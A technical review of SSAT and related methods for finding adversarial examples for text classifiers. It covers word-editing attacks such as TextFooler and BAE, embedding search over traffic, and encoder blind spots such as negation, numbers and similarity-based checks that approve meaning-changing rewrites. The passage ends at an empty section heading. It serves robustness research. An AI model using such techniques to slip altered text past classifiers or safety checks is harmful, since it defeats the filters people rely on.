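# Generating adversarial examples for text classifiers from unlabelled production data

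## Why a deployed classifier's own traffic is a source of adversarial examples

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes. Spam filters are text classifiers, and so is the part of a voice assistant that works out what a user wants. A classifier can be right nearly all the time and still give different answers to two sentences with the same meaning. An adversarial example is an input that has the same meaning as another input, and so the same correct class, but is classified differently. Most methods for producing adversarial examples take a sentence that the classifier gets right and edit it until the prediction changes. Another approach is to look for them in the requests that users already send. Le, Le and colleagues (2022) did this for a voice assistant at Amazon in *Semi-supervised Adversarial Text Generation based on Seq2Seq models*.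 Their method, SSAT (semi-supervised seq2seq-based adversarial text perturbation), uses a seq2seq (sequence-to-sequence) model, which takes in one text and produces another.

### Intents and slots

A voice assistant first converts a spoken request to text, called an utterance. A language-understanding model then extracts the intent, which is the kind of task the user wants done, and the slots, which are the labelled pieces of text that the request depends on. *MASSIVE* (FitzGerald, Hench et al., 2022), a data set of assistant requests in 51 languages, gives the example "what is the temperature in new york". The intent is weather_query, and the slots are weather_descriptor ("temperature") and place_name ("new york").

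When a classifier picks the wrong intent, the steps that follow usually fail too. *Snips Voice Platform* (Coucke, Saade and colleagues, 2018) describes an assistant that first classifies the intent of a request, then runs a slot model specific to that intent. If the classifier mistakes a music request for a weather question, the request goes to a slot model that extracts places and dates.

People phrase the same request in many ways, and some phrasings do not look like requests. FitzGerald and colleagues note that an assistant can respond to "it's cold in here" by turning up the heating. Le and colleagues report that assistants handle common commands very well but can react differently when a user paraphrases a command or merely changes an article. Benchmark scores reflect little of this variation. *A survey of joint intent detection and slot-filling models* (2021) reports that models had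 passed 99% intent accuracy on SNIPS, a widely used set of assistant requests with seven intents. The usual SNIPS test set has 700 utterances, according to *PIN* (2020), a paper on a model for the same task, so a model with 99% accuracy leaves only seven errors to learn from.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, give a definition that much of the field shares. Let F be the classifier and x a sentence. Then x′ is an adversarial example for x if

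F(x′) ≠ F(x) and Sim(x′, x) ≥ ε

where Sim is a function that scores the similarity of two sentences between 0 and 1, and ε is the lowest score allowed. They also want three things that the formula cannot express: people should give x′ the same label as x, it should have the same meaning, and it should read as fluent language. Sim is a stand-in for human judgement, and most of the trouble with adversarial text comes from how poor a stand-in it is.

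The formula doesn't require F(x) to be correct. If the classifier misread x, a changed prediction on x′ may be a correction. Attack software avoids this problem by skipping inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a documentation page for the popular open-source attack library TextAttack, gives an example with 200 film reviews. The classifier misjudged 43 of them, so the software attacked the other 157 and changed the prediction on 128, a success rate of 128/157, or 81.5%. Skipping misclassified inputs requires a correct label for every input, which live traffic doesn't have.

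Adversarial examples were first studied in images, where the definition is simpler. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, write it as x′ = x + Δx with ‖Δx‖ₚ < ε. Here x is an image, represented as a list of numbers, Δx is a small amount added to them, and the norm ‖·‖ₚ measures the total or largest change. If ε is small enough, nobody can see the difference, so a picture of a pig still looks like the same pig even when the classifier labels it an airliner. The bound on Δx therefore guarantees that the correct label has not changed, without anyone having to check.

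Nothing in text plays that role, because words are symbols and, as Gao and colleagues note, there is no agreed measure of the distance between two texts. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that two different texts are never indistinguishable, and that a tiny edit can reverse the meaning, as when Shakespeare's "summer's day" becomes a "winter's day". Distances between word vectors don't solve the problem. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) found that some vector models place "better" right beside "worst" because the two words occur in similar sentences. A small change to a text may therefore change its correct label, in which case the classifier should change its answer too.

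### Four methods that edit a sentence

Le and colleagues compare SSAT with four earlier methods. All four look for the words that most affect the prediction, alter them, and query the classifier until its output changes. None requires access to the model's internals.

DeepWordBug, a method by Gao and colleagues, misspells the words that most affect a classifier's prediction. It scores each word by how much the prediction changes without it, for instance when it is replaced with an "unknown" symbol. In the top-ranked words, it then swaps two letters (changing "artist" to "artsit", for example) or substitutes, deletes or inserts one. A classifier with a fixed dictionary treats the misspelled word as unknown and loses the information the original word carried.

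TextBugger, from Li and colleagues, uses five kinds of edit, called bugs. Four change characters by inserting a space inside the word, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, or substituting a lookalike character, as in "fo0lish". The fifth replaces the whole word with a near neighbour in a word-vector space. For each important word, the algorithm keeps the bug that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct class, and it stops if the text's similarity to the original falls below a threshold.

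TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues, replaces important words with synonyms and doesn't alter spelling. For each word, it takes up to 50 near neighbours and discards any that have a different part of speech or push the whole sentence's similarity to the original below a threshold ε. On a set of film reviews, changing about 6% of the words cut the accuracy of BERT, a pre-trained language model then among the strongest classifiers, from 90.9% to 13.6%.

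*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) criticizes TextFooler for picking synonyms without regard to context, which might change "poor" in "The restaurant service was poor" to "broke". BAE instead masks the word and uses BERT, which was trained to fill in blanks, to propose replacements that fit the context. These replacements can still mean the opposite of the original, such as "bad" for "good" in "the food was good", so BAE relies on a sentence-similarity score to filter them out. The paper's own results cast doubt on that score, because the variant of BAE that also inserts words scored higher on similarity than plain replacement, but human readers rated it lower.

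Le and colleagues compared all four methods using the TextAttack library, which includes only the replacement form of BAE, according to TextAttack's *Attack Recipes API*. TextAttack's developers advise against comparing these ready-made attacks directly, because each has its own constraints and a higher success rate may just reflect a looser one.

The following examples, which Le and colleagues picked from their SNIPS runs, all changed the classifier's prediction.

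| Method | Original utterance | Edited utterance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | rate this current novel 1 stars | arte this current novel 1 stZars |
| TextBugger | rate maps for lost lovers 1 of 6 | rate maps for lost lovers l of 6 |
| TextFooler | rate lamy of santa fe 5 of 6 stars | rhythm lamy of santa fe 5 of 6 celebs |
| BAE | i rate secret water as a 4 | i use tap music as a 4 |

No user would say any of these. TextFooler has taken "rate" for a noun to do with tempo and "stars" for famous people. DeepWordBug's "stZars" could hardly reach a voice assistant at all, since a speech recogniser of the kind Coucke and colleagues built assembles its output from a lexicon of known words. The same goes for TextBugger's trick of replacing the digit 1 with a letter l, which works on the eye and has no counterpart in speech. The BAE example is worse than unnatural. It no longer rates a book, so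 a classifier that drops the book-rating intent has arguably made no mistake. (SSAT's own entry in the comparison turns "rate this textbook a zero" into "give this textbook a three", which a person might well say, though it asks for a different rating.)

Hand-picked examples are weak evidence, but independent studies also find that word-editing methods can make text look altered or change its meaning. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people short reviews, some altered by one of nine such methods, including BAE and TextFooler. Participants suspected that a computer had altered 60% of the altered texts and 21% of the untouched ones. They also gave 28% of the altered texts a different label from the original, but they mislabelled 11% of the untouched texts too, so the edits account for roughly 17 percentage points of the 28. The methods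 fail in different ways. Readers recovered the right label for 86% of TextFooler's texts, about as often as for originals, but found most of them suspicious. For BAE's texts, they recovered it only 55% of the time, with just two labels to choose from. The reviews were up to 50 words long, whereas SNIPS requests average nine, so each changed word carries more of a request's meaning, and there is no reason to expect the methods to do better on them.

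Morris and colleagues measured how much of the reported success depends on lax standards by tightening TextFooler's similarity thresholds to match what human judges accept as the same meaning and adding a grammar check. The success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. The more worrying result for anyone who wants to repair a classifier is that training on the original TextFooler examples lowered its accuracy, while training on the stricter ones did not.

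### Two requests, one meaning, two labels

Suppose an assistant's traffic contains both "Turn off the TV" and "Please turn off the TV now", and the classifier assigns the first to HomeAutomation and the second to Wikipedia. Le and colleagues use this pair to illustrate their method. The two requests mean the same thing, so they have the same correct label. At least one prediction must therefore be wrong, and nobody has to label either request to know this.

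Let y(u) be the correct intent of an utterance u. If u and v mean the same thing, then y(u) = y(v). If F(u) ≠ F(v) as well, then F(u) ≠ y(u), F(v) ≠ y(v), or both.

Using production traffic removes one of the two difficulties of editing, since text written by users is already natural. The other difficulty remains, because something still has to decide whether u and v mean the same thing. If that decision is wrong, the classifier may have been right to give them different labels.

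The argument also assumes that the correct label depends on meaning alone, which is not true of every task. Morris and colleagues mention a classifier that distinguishes Modern from Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. The assumption is safer for intents, since an intent describes what the user wants. Comparing labels also cannot reveal consistent mistakes. If the classifier sends both TV requests to Wikipedia, their labels agree and the pair is never found. The number of disagreeing pairs can differ from the number of errors. Ten correctly classified phrasings of a request and one misclassified phrasing make ten disagreeing pairs but only one error. Disagreeing pairs each guarantee a separate error only if they have no utterance in common.

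Traffic is attractive because there is so much of it. Companies typically hold far more unlabelled requests than carefully labelled ones, and the unlabelled ones include odd phrasings that a small test set misses.

The word "adversarial" is a little misleading here. Much of the literature has a real adversary in mind, such as someone who rewords fake news to get it past a detector, an example Dyrmishi and colleagues discuss. A person asking an assistant to turn off the television is not trying to deceive it. Le and colleagues set out to find the kinds of input likely to cause errors and to make the model behave more steadily on rare phrasings. An attacker wants an edit that no reader will notice, whereas the operator of an assistant wants a phrasing that real users will produce, regardless of how many words it shares with the original. The operator also has the traffic, which an outside attacker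 normally does not.

### The SSAT pipeline and its data

SSAT first runs the classifier under test, or target model, on live traffic and uses its predicted classes as pseudo-labels in place of human ones. A nearest-neighbour search over sentence embeddings (vectors that lie close together when sentences are similar) then finds pairs of close utterances with different pseudo-labels. A paraphrase detector, which is a classifier trained on labelled requests, keeps the pairs it classifies as having the same meaning. SSAT then trains T5, a pre-trained seq2seq model, on these pairs to turn an utterance into variants that the target model may misclassify. Le and colleagues use the variants both to test the target model and to retrain it.

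The paper tests this on four data sets, only two of which contain real traffic. These are commercial sets, in German and French, from a virtual assistant. Their unlabelled data are users' spoken requests, anonymised and transcribed by speech recognition. The paper does not give the size of either set.

*PIN* simulated the traffic for SNIPS by removing the labels from 11,000 of the 13,084 training utterances and keeping the other 2,084 labelled to train the target model. It describes SNIPS as collected from the Snips assistant, but Coucke and colleagues, who made the dataset, explain that Snips collected no user data. Crowd workers wrote each request for a given intent and given slot values, and at least two of three other workers had to approve the wording, spelling and intent. This procedure removes the kind of odd input that mining is supposed to find. It also produced seven classes of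 about equal size, which real traffic is unlikely to have.

MASSIVE, which is not traffic either, was made by FitzGerald and colleagues, who had professional translators adapt an existing English data set, SLURP, into 50 other languages. It has 60 intents and 55 slot types. Le and colleagues treated the training part as unlabelled traffic and trained the target model on the validation and test parts. The training part is a little over twice the size of the other two together, so the surplus of unlabelled data is modest compared with what a deployed assistant gathers. Le and colleagues do not say which utterances remained for testing once the test part had gone into training.

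Le and colleagues fine-tuned a version of BERT on the labelled data as each target model, using a German BERT for the German assistant and a multilingual one for MASSIVE. They report accuracy above 90% for every model. Published systems reach 99% on SNIPS, but the comparison is not quite fair because Le and colleagues' model was trained on less than a sixth of the usual labels. It may also make more mistakes than a fully trained classifier, which would make it an easier target for any method that searches for mistakes.

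## Finding close utterances that the model classifies differently

SSAT needs pairs of utterances that mean the same thing but get different labels from the target model. A million utterances make about 500 billion pairs, far too many to run through a paraphrase detector. Le and colleagues therefore select candidate pairs with a measure of closeness that takes less compute, and run the detector only on those. Later steps can't recover pairs that this search misses.

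### From traffic to candidate pairs

For each utterance in the live traffic, the target model outputs a probability for every intent, and the most probable intent becomes the pseudo-label. Developers usually retrain a model on its pseudo-labels as though people had supplied them, so the model learns its own mistakes again. Qiu, Cho and colleagues (2019) tried this on SNIPS in *Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Learning for Natural Language Understanding*, and intent accuracy rose from 92.57% to 92.86%, a gain of two utterances in a test set of 700. SSAT can use even a wrong pseudo-label, provided that a close utterance has a different one.

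Next, Le and colleagues convert each utterance into a vector using Sentence-BERT, which Nils Reimers and Iryna Gurevych published in 2019. Ordinary BERT produces a separate vector for each word or word fragment. Sentence-BERT combines these into one vector for the whole sentence, typically a list of 768 numbers. Reimers and Gurevych trained it on pairs of sentences with human judgements of how their meanings relate, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. Sentence-BERT processes each utterance once, so a million utterances take a million runs, compared with about 500 billion if it had to process every pair.

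The distance between two utterances with vectors a and b is the L2 distance, also known as Euclidean distance:

d(a, b) = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₇₆₈ − b₇₆₈)²)

Many studies of embeddings instead report cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If every vector has length 1, d² = 2 − 2 × cosine, so both measures rank neighbours in the same order. For example, a cosine of 0.96 corresponds to a distance of about 0.28.

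For each utterance, the search retrieves the k nearest others and pairs the utterance with each of them. It then discards the pairs whose pseudo-labels match and keeps the rest as candidates. The two requests to turn off the TV are kept because one is labelled HomeAutomation and the other Wikipedia.

Le and colleagues set no maximum distance between neighbours. An utterance with no paraphrase in the data still has k nearest neighbours, however far away they are, so a candidate pair is close only relative to the other utterances in the data.

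### Searching a large index

Le and colleagues run the search with FAISS, Facebook's open-source library for finding similar vectors. The simplest method calculates the distance from each utterance to every other. The 11,000 utterances of simulated SNIPS traffic require about 121 million distances, which an ordinary computer can calculate in seconds. A million utterances require a trillion distances, which is still feasible on graphics processors, and a hundred million utterances require 10,000 trillion.

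Approximate indexes need fewer comparisons because they search only some of the vectors. One common kind uses a clustering algorithm to choose, say, 1,000 centres, and assigns each vector to the cell of its nearest centre. To find an utterance's neighbours, the program compares its vector with the 1,000 centres and then with the vectors in the ten nearest cells. If a million vectors are spread evenly across the cells, those ten hold 10,000 of them, so the search takes 11,000 comparisons, while an exact search takes a million.

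Storing the vectors also takes a lot of memory. At four bytes per number, a vector of 768 numbers takes about 3 kilobytes, and a hundred million of them take about 300 gigabytes. FAISS can compress vectors by product quantisation, which cuts each vector into short pieces and replaces each piece with the index of the most similar entry in a learned codebook. With 64 pieces and one byte for each, the vector shrinks to 64 bytes.

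Both shortcuts miss some neighbours. A close paraphrase may lie just across a cell boundary, in a cell that the program never searches. Compression makes distances less exact, so utterances at nearly equal distances can swap ranks, and one that belongs in the top k can drop out. Searching more cells recovers some of the missed neighbours, and an operator can estimate how many remain by running an exact search on a sample. These misses are tolerable here because each one loses only one possible example, and a misclassified utterance often has several possible partners. Le and colleagues do not report the type of index they used or the value of k.

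Repeated requests can do more damage than approximation. If a thousand users say "turn off the TV", the nearest neighbours of each copy are other copies, at distance zero and with the same pseudo-label, so a search with k = 5 may return only copies. Qiu and colleagues found 12,895 distinct utterances among the 13,084 in SNIPS, even though crowd workers wrote them for the dataset. Live traffic surely has a far higher share of repeats. Removing exact duplicates before building the index solves most of the problem, though Le and colleagues do not mention doing so.

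### Where to look for neighbours

The SSAT paper describes this search in three different ways. In the main text, Le and colleagues search all traffic and then drop pairs with the same label. In the appendix, they first group the utterances by pseudo-label. The pseudo-code (Algorithm 2) then finds each utterance's k nearest neighbours in each of the other classes, but the accompanying text describes only k pairs per utterance, drawn from all the other classes together.

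With k = 5, the three descriptions give very different numbers of pairs. The table counts a pair twice if each utterance retrieves the other.

| Description | Where it searches | Pairs per utterance with 60 intents | Pairs from the SNIPS traffic (7 intents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | All traffic, then drops same-label pairs | 0 to 5 | At most 55,000 |
| Appendix, prose | All utterances with a different pseudo-label | 5 | 55,000 |
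| Appendix, Algorithm 2 | Each other class separately | 295 | 330,000 |

Algorithm 2 produces 295 pairs per utterance, because it takes five neighbours from each of the 59 other classes. It would pair "turn off the TV" with the five closest weather questions, the five closest music requests and so on through every other intent, and send all of these pairs to the paraphrase detector. Almost none of them would mean the same thing. The number of pairs also doesn't depend on the target model's accuracy, since a perfect classifier would produce 295 per utterance too. Searching all traffic is more sensible, because an utterance produces no pairs if its neighbours all have the same label as it does.

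Distant pairs do harm because the paraphrase detector is imperfect. If it wrongly accepted 1% of pairs with different meanings, it would let through about 3,300 false pairs out of 330,000 SNIPS pairs. The target model is more than 90% accurate, so if it does as well on the traffic, it makes at most 1,100 errors there. A single error can produce several genuine pairs, but there could easily be as many false ones.

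Algorithm 2 does have an advantage when errors come in groups. If ten phrasings of a request are classified correctly and one is misclassified, a search over all traffic may pair each of the ten only with others of the ten. It still finds the error when it searches from the misclassified phrasing, whose neighbours are the correct ones. But if twenty phrasings all go to the wrong intent, perhaps because they mention a new device, the five nearest neighbours of each may be others from the same twenty, and then the search finds nothing. Algorithm 2 searches only among utterances with other labels, so it compares each phrasing with utterances outside the group.

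The appendix's prose version has the same advantage with 5 pairs per utterance instead of 295, and it seems the best of the three designs, especially with a limit on distance. It is unclear which design produced the published results. This can't be inferred from the numbers either, because Le and colleagues do not report how many candidate pairs their search found or how many the detector kept.

### Measuring how much two predictions differ

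Comparing pseudo-labels ignores how much the model's probabilities differ between two utterances. If the probability of HomeAutomation is 51% for one phrasing and 49% for another, the label may change even though the model's output is almost the same. A drop from 99% to 51% leaves the label unchanged, so the search doesn't record the pair.

Contrastive active learning (CAL), a method that Margatina, Vernikos and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Active Learning by Acquiring Contrastive Examples*, measures the size of the difference. Active learning is the problem of choosing which unlabelled texts people should label, so that a limited budget improves a classifier as much as possible. For each unlabelled text x, CAL finds the k nearest labelled texts x₁, …, xₖ and calculates a score:

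s(x) = (1/k) × [KL(p₁ ‖ p) + … + KL(pₖ ‖ p)]

Here p is the list of probabilities that the model gives for x, and pᵢ is the list for the neighbour xᵢ. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(c) × ln(P(c) / Q(c)), summed over the classes c

It is zero when P and Q are identical, and large when a class that is likely under P has little probability under Q. People then label the highest-scoring texts.

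Margatina and colleagues give an example with two classes and a neighbour whose probabilities are (0.8, 0.2). If the unlabelled text has probabilities (0.6, 0.4), the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. If it has (0.4, 0.6), the divergence is about 0.33. Only the text with (0.4, 0.6) has a different predicted class from its neighbour, so only that text would form a candidate pair in SSAT.

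The pair with the higher score does not always have different labels, although it does in this example. A neighbour at (0.99, 0.01) and a text at (0.6, 0.4) have a divergence of 0.46, while a neighbour at (0.55, 0.45) and a text at (0.45, 0.55) have a divergence of only 0.02. CAL would rank the first pair far above the second, even though only the second pair has different predicted classes. Margatina and colleagues acknowledge that a high score does not guarantee different predicted classes.

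CAL also measures closeness differently from SSAT, using vectors from the classifier itself instead of a separate encoder. These are the vectors that BERT computes for a marker at the start of each text and passes to the classifier's final layer. Two texts with nearly identical vectors get nearly identical probabilities, so CAL tends to find texts on which the model is unsure. A request that the model confidently misclassifies probably lies far from its paraphrases in the model's own space, and a separate encoder is more likely to place them close together.

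#### How well CAL works

Margatina and colleagues tested CAL on seven data sets, including film reviews, news stories, medical abstracts and pairs of questions. Each run started with a BERT classifier trained on 1% of the data and added labels in batches of 2%, up to 15%. The strongest competitor was entropy sampling, which ignores neighbours and selects the texts where the model's probabilities are most even. CAL did best on the three topic-classification sets and was slightly ahead of entropy sampling on three others. On the last, SST-2, most methods did about equally well.

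They also tested three of the classifiers on text from a different source, and CAL gave a clear gain for one of them. A classifier trained on SST-2, a set of short film-review excerpts, and tested on longer reviews from IMDB reached 79.0% accuracy with CAL, 75.4% with entropy and 76.3% with random selection. With the two datasets swapped, entropy reached 85.5% and CAL 85.0%, a gap much smaller than the variation between runs. A classifier trained on question pairs and tested on Twitter data reached 86.2% with CAL and 85.9% with random selection.

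Experiments on the news data that changed one part of CAL at a time help explain why it works. Selecting the texts with the lowest scores produced no improvement, even after people had labelled 15% of the pool, so the score identifies informative texts. Choosing between the average, maximum and median divergence over the neighbours made little difference. The choice of vectors mattered much more. CAL did far worse with vectors from a BERT model that had not been fine-tuned for the task, and with vectors based on word frequencies.

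This result doesn't necessarily count against SSAT, which also takes its vectors from outside the classifier. Neither alternative in the experiment was Sentence-BERT, which is trained to place similar sentences close together. The experiment also measured how much a classifier learns from newly labelled texts, not how many of its errors a search can find.

Later evidence is less favourable to CAL. Kanganis and Keith (2025), in *OP-FED*, considered it for choosing which sentences to label from transcripts of the US Federal Reserve's policy meetings. In initial simulations on New York Times articles and reader comments, entropy matched a fully trained model after labelling about 8% of the pool and beat every other method, including CAL, so they used entropy for the transcripts. Their version of CAL used cosine distance instead of Euclidean distance and a newer model, ModernBERT, which may explain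 part of the difference. CAL is also slower than entropy, averaging 1,482 seconds per round of selection in the original CAL experiments, compared with 397 for entropy.

Neighbours may therefore add little when the aim is to decide what people should label. SSAT needs them because, if the model gives two paraphrases different labels, at least one label must be wrong. When the model is merely unsure about an utterance, its label may still be right, and someone would have to check. An operator could still use CAL's divergence to rank SSAT's candidate pairs, putting pairs with confident, conflicting predictions ahead of pairs in which both probabilities are near one half.

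### Linking paraphrases in a graph

In *Efficient Semi-Supervised Learning for Natural Language Understanding by Optimizing Diversity* (2019), Cho, Xie and colleagues at Amazon Alexa considered paraphrase detection as a way to select unlabelled utterances for training a particular function of an assistant. This was three years before SSAT, and their aim was to get more training data rather than to find errors.

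Qiu and colleagues, from the same group, built a graph in which each node is an utterance and each link joins two paraphrases. They used SNIPS, with 1,310 labelled utterances and 11,774 whose labels they hid. They represented each utterance as the average of its word vectors. A small neural network took the vectors of two utterances, their difference and their product, and estimated the probability that the utterances were paraphrases. They trained the network on 2.8 million general-purpose sentence pairs and linked only utterances that scored above 0.99.

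The graph had 52,876 links, or about eight per utterance. Its 12,895 utterances make about 83 million possible pairs, so fewer than one in a thousand became a link. A small network can score 83 million pairs, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the traffic, and the detector in SSAT is a much larger model. A nearest-neighbour search keeps the number of pairs to score manageable.

They then used the links to spread labels from labelled utterances to unlabelled ones and retrained the assistant's model. The better of their two methods, a neural network that combines information from neighbouring nodes, raised intent accuracy from 92.57% to 93.14%, or four more correct utterances in a test set of 700. The gain was clearer in a measure that counts errors in both intents and slots, which fell from 67.43% to 63.86%. Their other method, which followed random paths along the links, lowered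 intent accuracy to 73.43%. One possible reason is that too many links joined requests with different intents, so labels could spread to the wrong requests within a few steps. Qiu and colleagues expected the paraphrase network to do worse on assistant requests than on the general text it was trained on, where its F-score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 98.39%.

The same graph could help find errors. If a link joins two utterances with different pseudo-labels, either the classifier or the link is wrong. Qiu and colleagues did not use the graph this way, but they suggest that links could come from users who repeat or rephrase a request. Such links would not require the paraphrases to have similar wording.

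### Errors that neighbours share

The search cannot find a mistake that two neighbours share, and neighbours share mistakes more often than chance would predict because a classifier tends to treat similar texts alike. If a model misclassified 5% of utterances and its errors were independent, 9.5% of pairs would contain exactly one error and 0.25% would contain two. If instead the neighbour of a misclassified utterance were also misclassified 60% of the time, 4% of pairs would contain exactly one error and 3% would contain two. In that case, if the two wrong labels always matched, the search would miss three of every seven pairs that contain an error.

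The 60% figure is invented, but the problem is real. The closer two utterances are, the more likely they are to be paraphrases, and the less likely the model is to classify them differently. SSAT's target model and encoder are both versions of BERT, which probably makes the problem worse, because wording that has little effect on one may also have little effect on the other.

In one variant of CAL, Margatina and colleagues used the neighbours' true labels instead of their predicted probabilities. Comparing predictions on live traffic with the true labels of nearby training utterances could expose a group of requests that the model gets wrong in the same way, if someone has labelled a similar request. The variant was slightly worse than standard CAL for active learning, but that is weak evidence about how well it would find shared errors.

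### When similar wording hides a different meaning

Embeddings can also place requests for opposite things close together. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes this to opposites occurring in similar contexts, which is also why the word vectors for "better" and "worst" are close.

*Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) has the most relevant measurements for an assistant. It compares requests such as "I want to order a pizza" with another request for the same intent ("I need pizza") and with a negated version ("I don't want to order pizza"). A Sentence-BERT model placed the same-intent request closer to the original than the negated one in only 22.6% of cases, and none of the other three encoders tested did better than 24.0%.

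These figures make the problem look worse than it is for SSAT, since two requests with the same intent need not be paraphrases. "Play some jazz" and "put on the new Taylor Swift album" have the same intent but little else in common, so "don't play any jazz" understandably lies closer to the first. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) reports a fairer comparison, using sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Among the most similar pairs, the models placed the near-paraphrase closer to the original than the negated sentence in 77% of cases. Among the next most similar pairs, rated between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the negated sentence was closer about half the time.

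Shared wording accounts for much of this. Adding "don't" leaves the rest of a sentence intact, whereas a paraphrase may replace nearly every word. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) wrote a reversal and a faithful rewording of each of 20 short texts. The reversals shared about 72% of their words with the original, and the rewordings about 6%. Across nine encoder set-ups, the reversal was closer to the original than the rewording was in all 180 comparisons. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that overlapped equally with the original, the two best encoders scored a random paraphrase above a random reversal 79% to 90% of the time. The samples are small, with ten pairs for each combination of task, meaning and overlap, and all come from one project.

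A much larger study from the same summer also found that embeddings register negation when word overlap offers little help. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the translation of an English sentence lay closer to that sentence than to an altered version of it. The translation has few words in common with either. Across more than 275 languages, negation was easier to detect than the other three kinds of change: swapping who did what to whom, replacing a word with its opposite, and replacing a word with a more general one. No model was perfect. The models also did better on single sentences than on paragraphs, which should help with an assistant, because its users speak in short requests.

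So embeddings contain information about negation, but differences in wording can easily affect the distance between two utterances more than negation does. A nearest-neighbour search will retrieve "don't play music" for "play music", and a good classifier will give the two requests different labels. The pair then looks like an adversarial example, and only the paraphrase detector can remove it.

Numbers are probably a harder case. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number. On average, the models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models built on large language models averaged 56%, and smaller encoders of the kind that SSAT uses averaged 51%. The test is demanding because a model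 has to represent that 20 is more than 15, not merely that the numbers differ, and it uses artificial sentences about finance. Frias's audit is closer to the present problem. It included a deployed safety check that uses cosine similarity to decide whether a rewritten instruction still means the same. The check approved all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and the similarity scores were among the most misleading when a quantity or unit changed.

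"Set volume to 3" and "set volume to 6" will usually be close neighbours. Unlike a request and its negation, they have the same correct intent, so the target model has made an error if it gives them different labels. But they are not paraphrases, because a user who asks for 3 does not want 6. A strict paraphrase detector will discard the pair, and the error will be lost. If a laxer detector keeps the pair, the generator trained on it may learn to change numbers.

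### Paraphrases that are not neighbours

A detector that removes false candidates cannot recover a paraphrase that the search never retrieved. This can happen with rewordings like Frias's, which have 6% of their words in common with the original. If the search retrieves the five requests nearest to "turn the volume down" from a large body of traffic, it may miss "could you make it a bit quieter in here" because hundreds of other requests contain the word "volume".

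Indirect requests are the extreme case. Zhang and colleagues also compared each original request with one that only hints at the same intent, such as "I am really hungry" for ordering food. The Sentence-BERT model placed the hint closer to the original than the negated request was in 3.9% of cases. Classifiers probably get unusual phrasings like these wrong most often, and these phrasings are also the hardest to match with a plainer version.

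Their results are better in the other direction, with the plain request closer to the hint than the negated one was 68.9% of the time. SSAT searches from every utterance, so it can find the plain equivalent of an odd phrasing even if a search from the plain request would never retrieve that phrasing. But to reach the top k, the plain request must be closer than nearly all the other utterances in the traffic, which is much harder than being closer than one negated sentence. A larger k improves the odds but gives the detector more false candidates to reject.

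## Deciding whether two utterances mean the same

In most candidate pairs, the classifier is right to give the two utterances different labels. "Play this song from my blues playlist" and "add this song to my blues playlist" share nearly all their words but ask for different things, so they should get different intents. Since the search keeps only close utterances with different labels, it collects pairs from the boundaries between classes, where similar requests often have different correct labels.

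Suppose the search looks at 100,000 pairs of neighbours, of which 80,000 have the same correct intent and 20,000 have different ones. A model that gives different labels to 4% of the same-intent pairs and 95% of the different-intent pairs produces 22,200 candidates. Only 3,200 of these, or 14%, are same-intent pairs, in which the model must have mislabelled at least one utterance. If a better model gives different labels to only 1% of the same-intent pairs, the share falls to 4%. A more accurate classifier therefore leaves the paraphrase detector with more false candidates to reject for each real one.

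### Why similarity scores were not enough

Requiring a higher similarity score doesn't work well for removing false candidates, although it would be the simplest method. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) describes the same problem in semantic caches, which store a language model's answers and reuse them for similar questions. Adding a constraint to a question changes the correct answer but barely changes the question's embedding, so the similarity scores of correct and incorrect matches overlap.

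TextFooler and GeneticAttack try to fool classifiers by swapping words for synonyms. Both only allow replacements whose word vectors are close to the original's, but this doesn't guarantee that the meaning stays the same. In 2020, Morris and colleagues asked crowd workers how strongly they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), that the changes these methods made to reviews preserved the meaning. TextFooler's reviews averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, both below the minimum average of 4 that the researchers proposed.

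The wording of the question put to raters matters. Earlier studies often asked how "similar" two texts were, and people may well call two texts similar when they differ by one word, even if that word reverses the meaning. People also disagree when the question is clear. Ten workers rated each altered review, and on average only about five chose the most common answer.

To bring the average rating up to about 4, Morris and colleagues had to raise the minimum cosine similarity to 0.9 for swapped words and 0.98 for whole sentences. Together with a grammar check, these stricter thresholds brought TextFooler's success rate below 20%. A sentence threshold of 0.98 is workable when a program changes a word or two, but on live traffic it would probably discard most of users' freer rewordings, which are the ones an operator most wants to find.

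Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, blamed the encoders. A widely used one gave "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a cosine similarity of 0.90. They built a replacement by averaging the vectors from seven classifiers trained on labelled data, which lowered the score for that pair to 0.63. They also had five people judge the altered texts. With the old encoder, TextFooler changed the prediction on 96.4% of film reviews, but only 41.5% when they counted just the texts that people accepted as similar in meaning. With the new encoder, the share that people accepted was 61.4%. The last two figures may still be too high, because the researchers asked whether the texts had "similar meaning", the kind of wording that Morris and colleagues had warned against.

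Recent attacks still often change a text's meaning or its correct label. In a small human check in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024), only 59% of one method's adversarial examples and 50% of another's kept their correct label. *LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o to check whether texts altered by five attacks kept their original meaning, and the best score on film reviews was 66%.

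### SSAT's definition of a paraphrase

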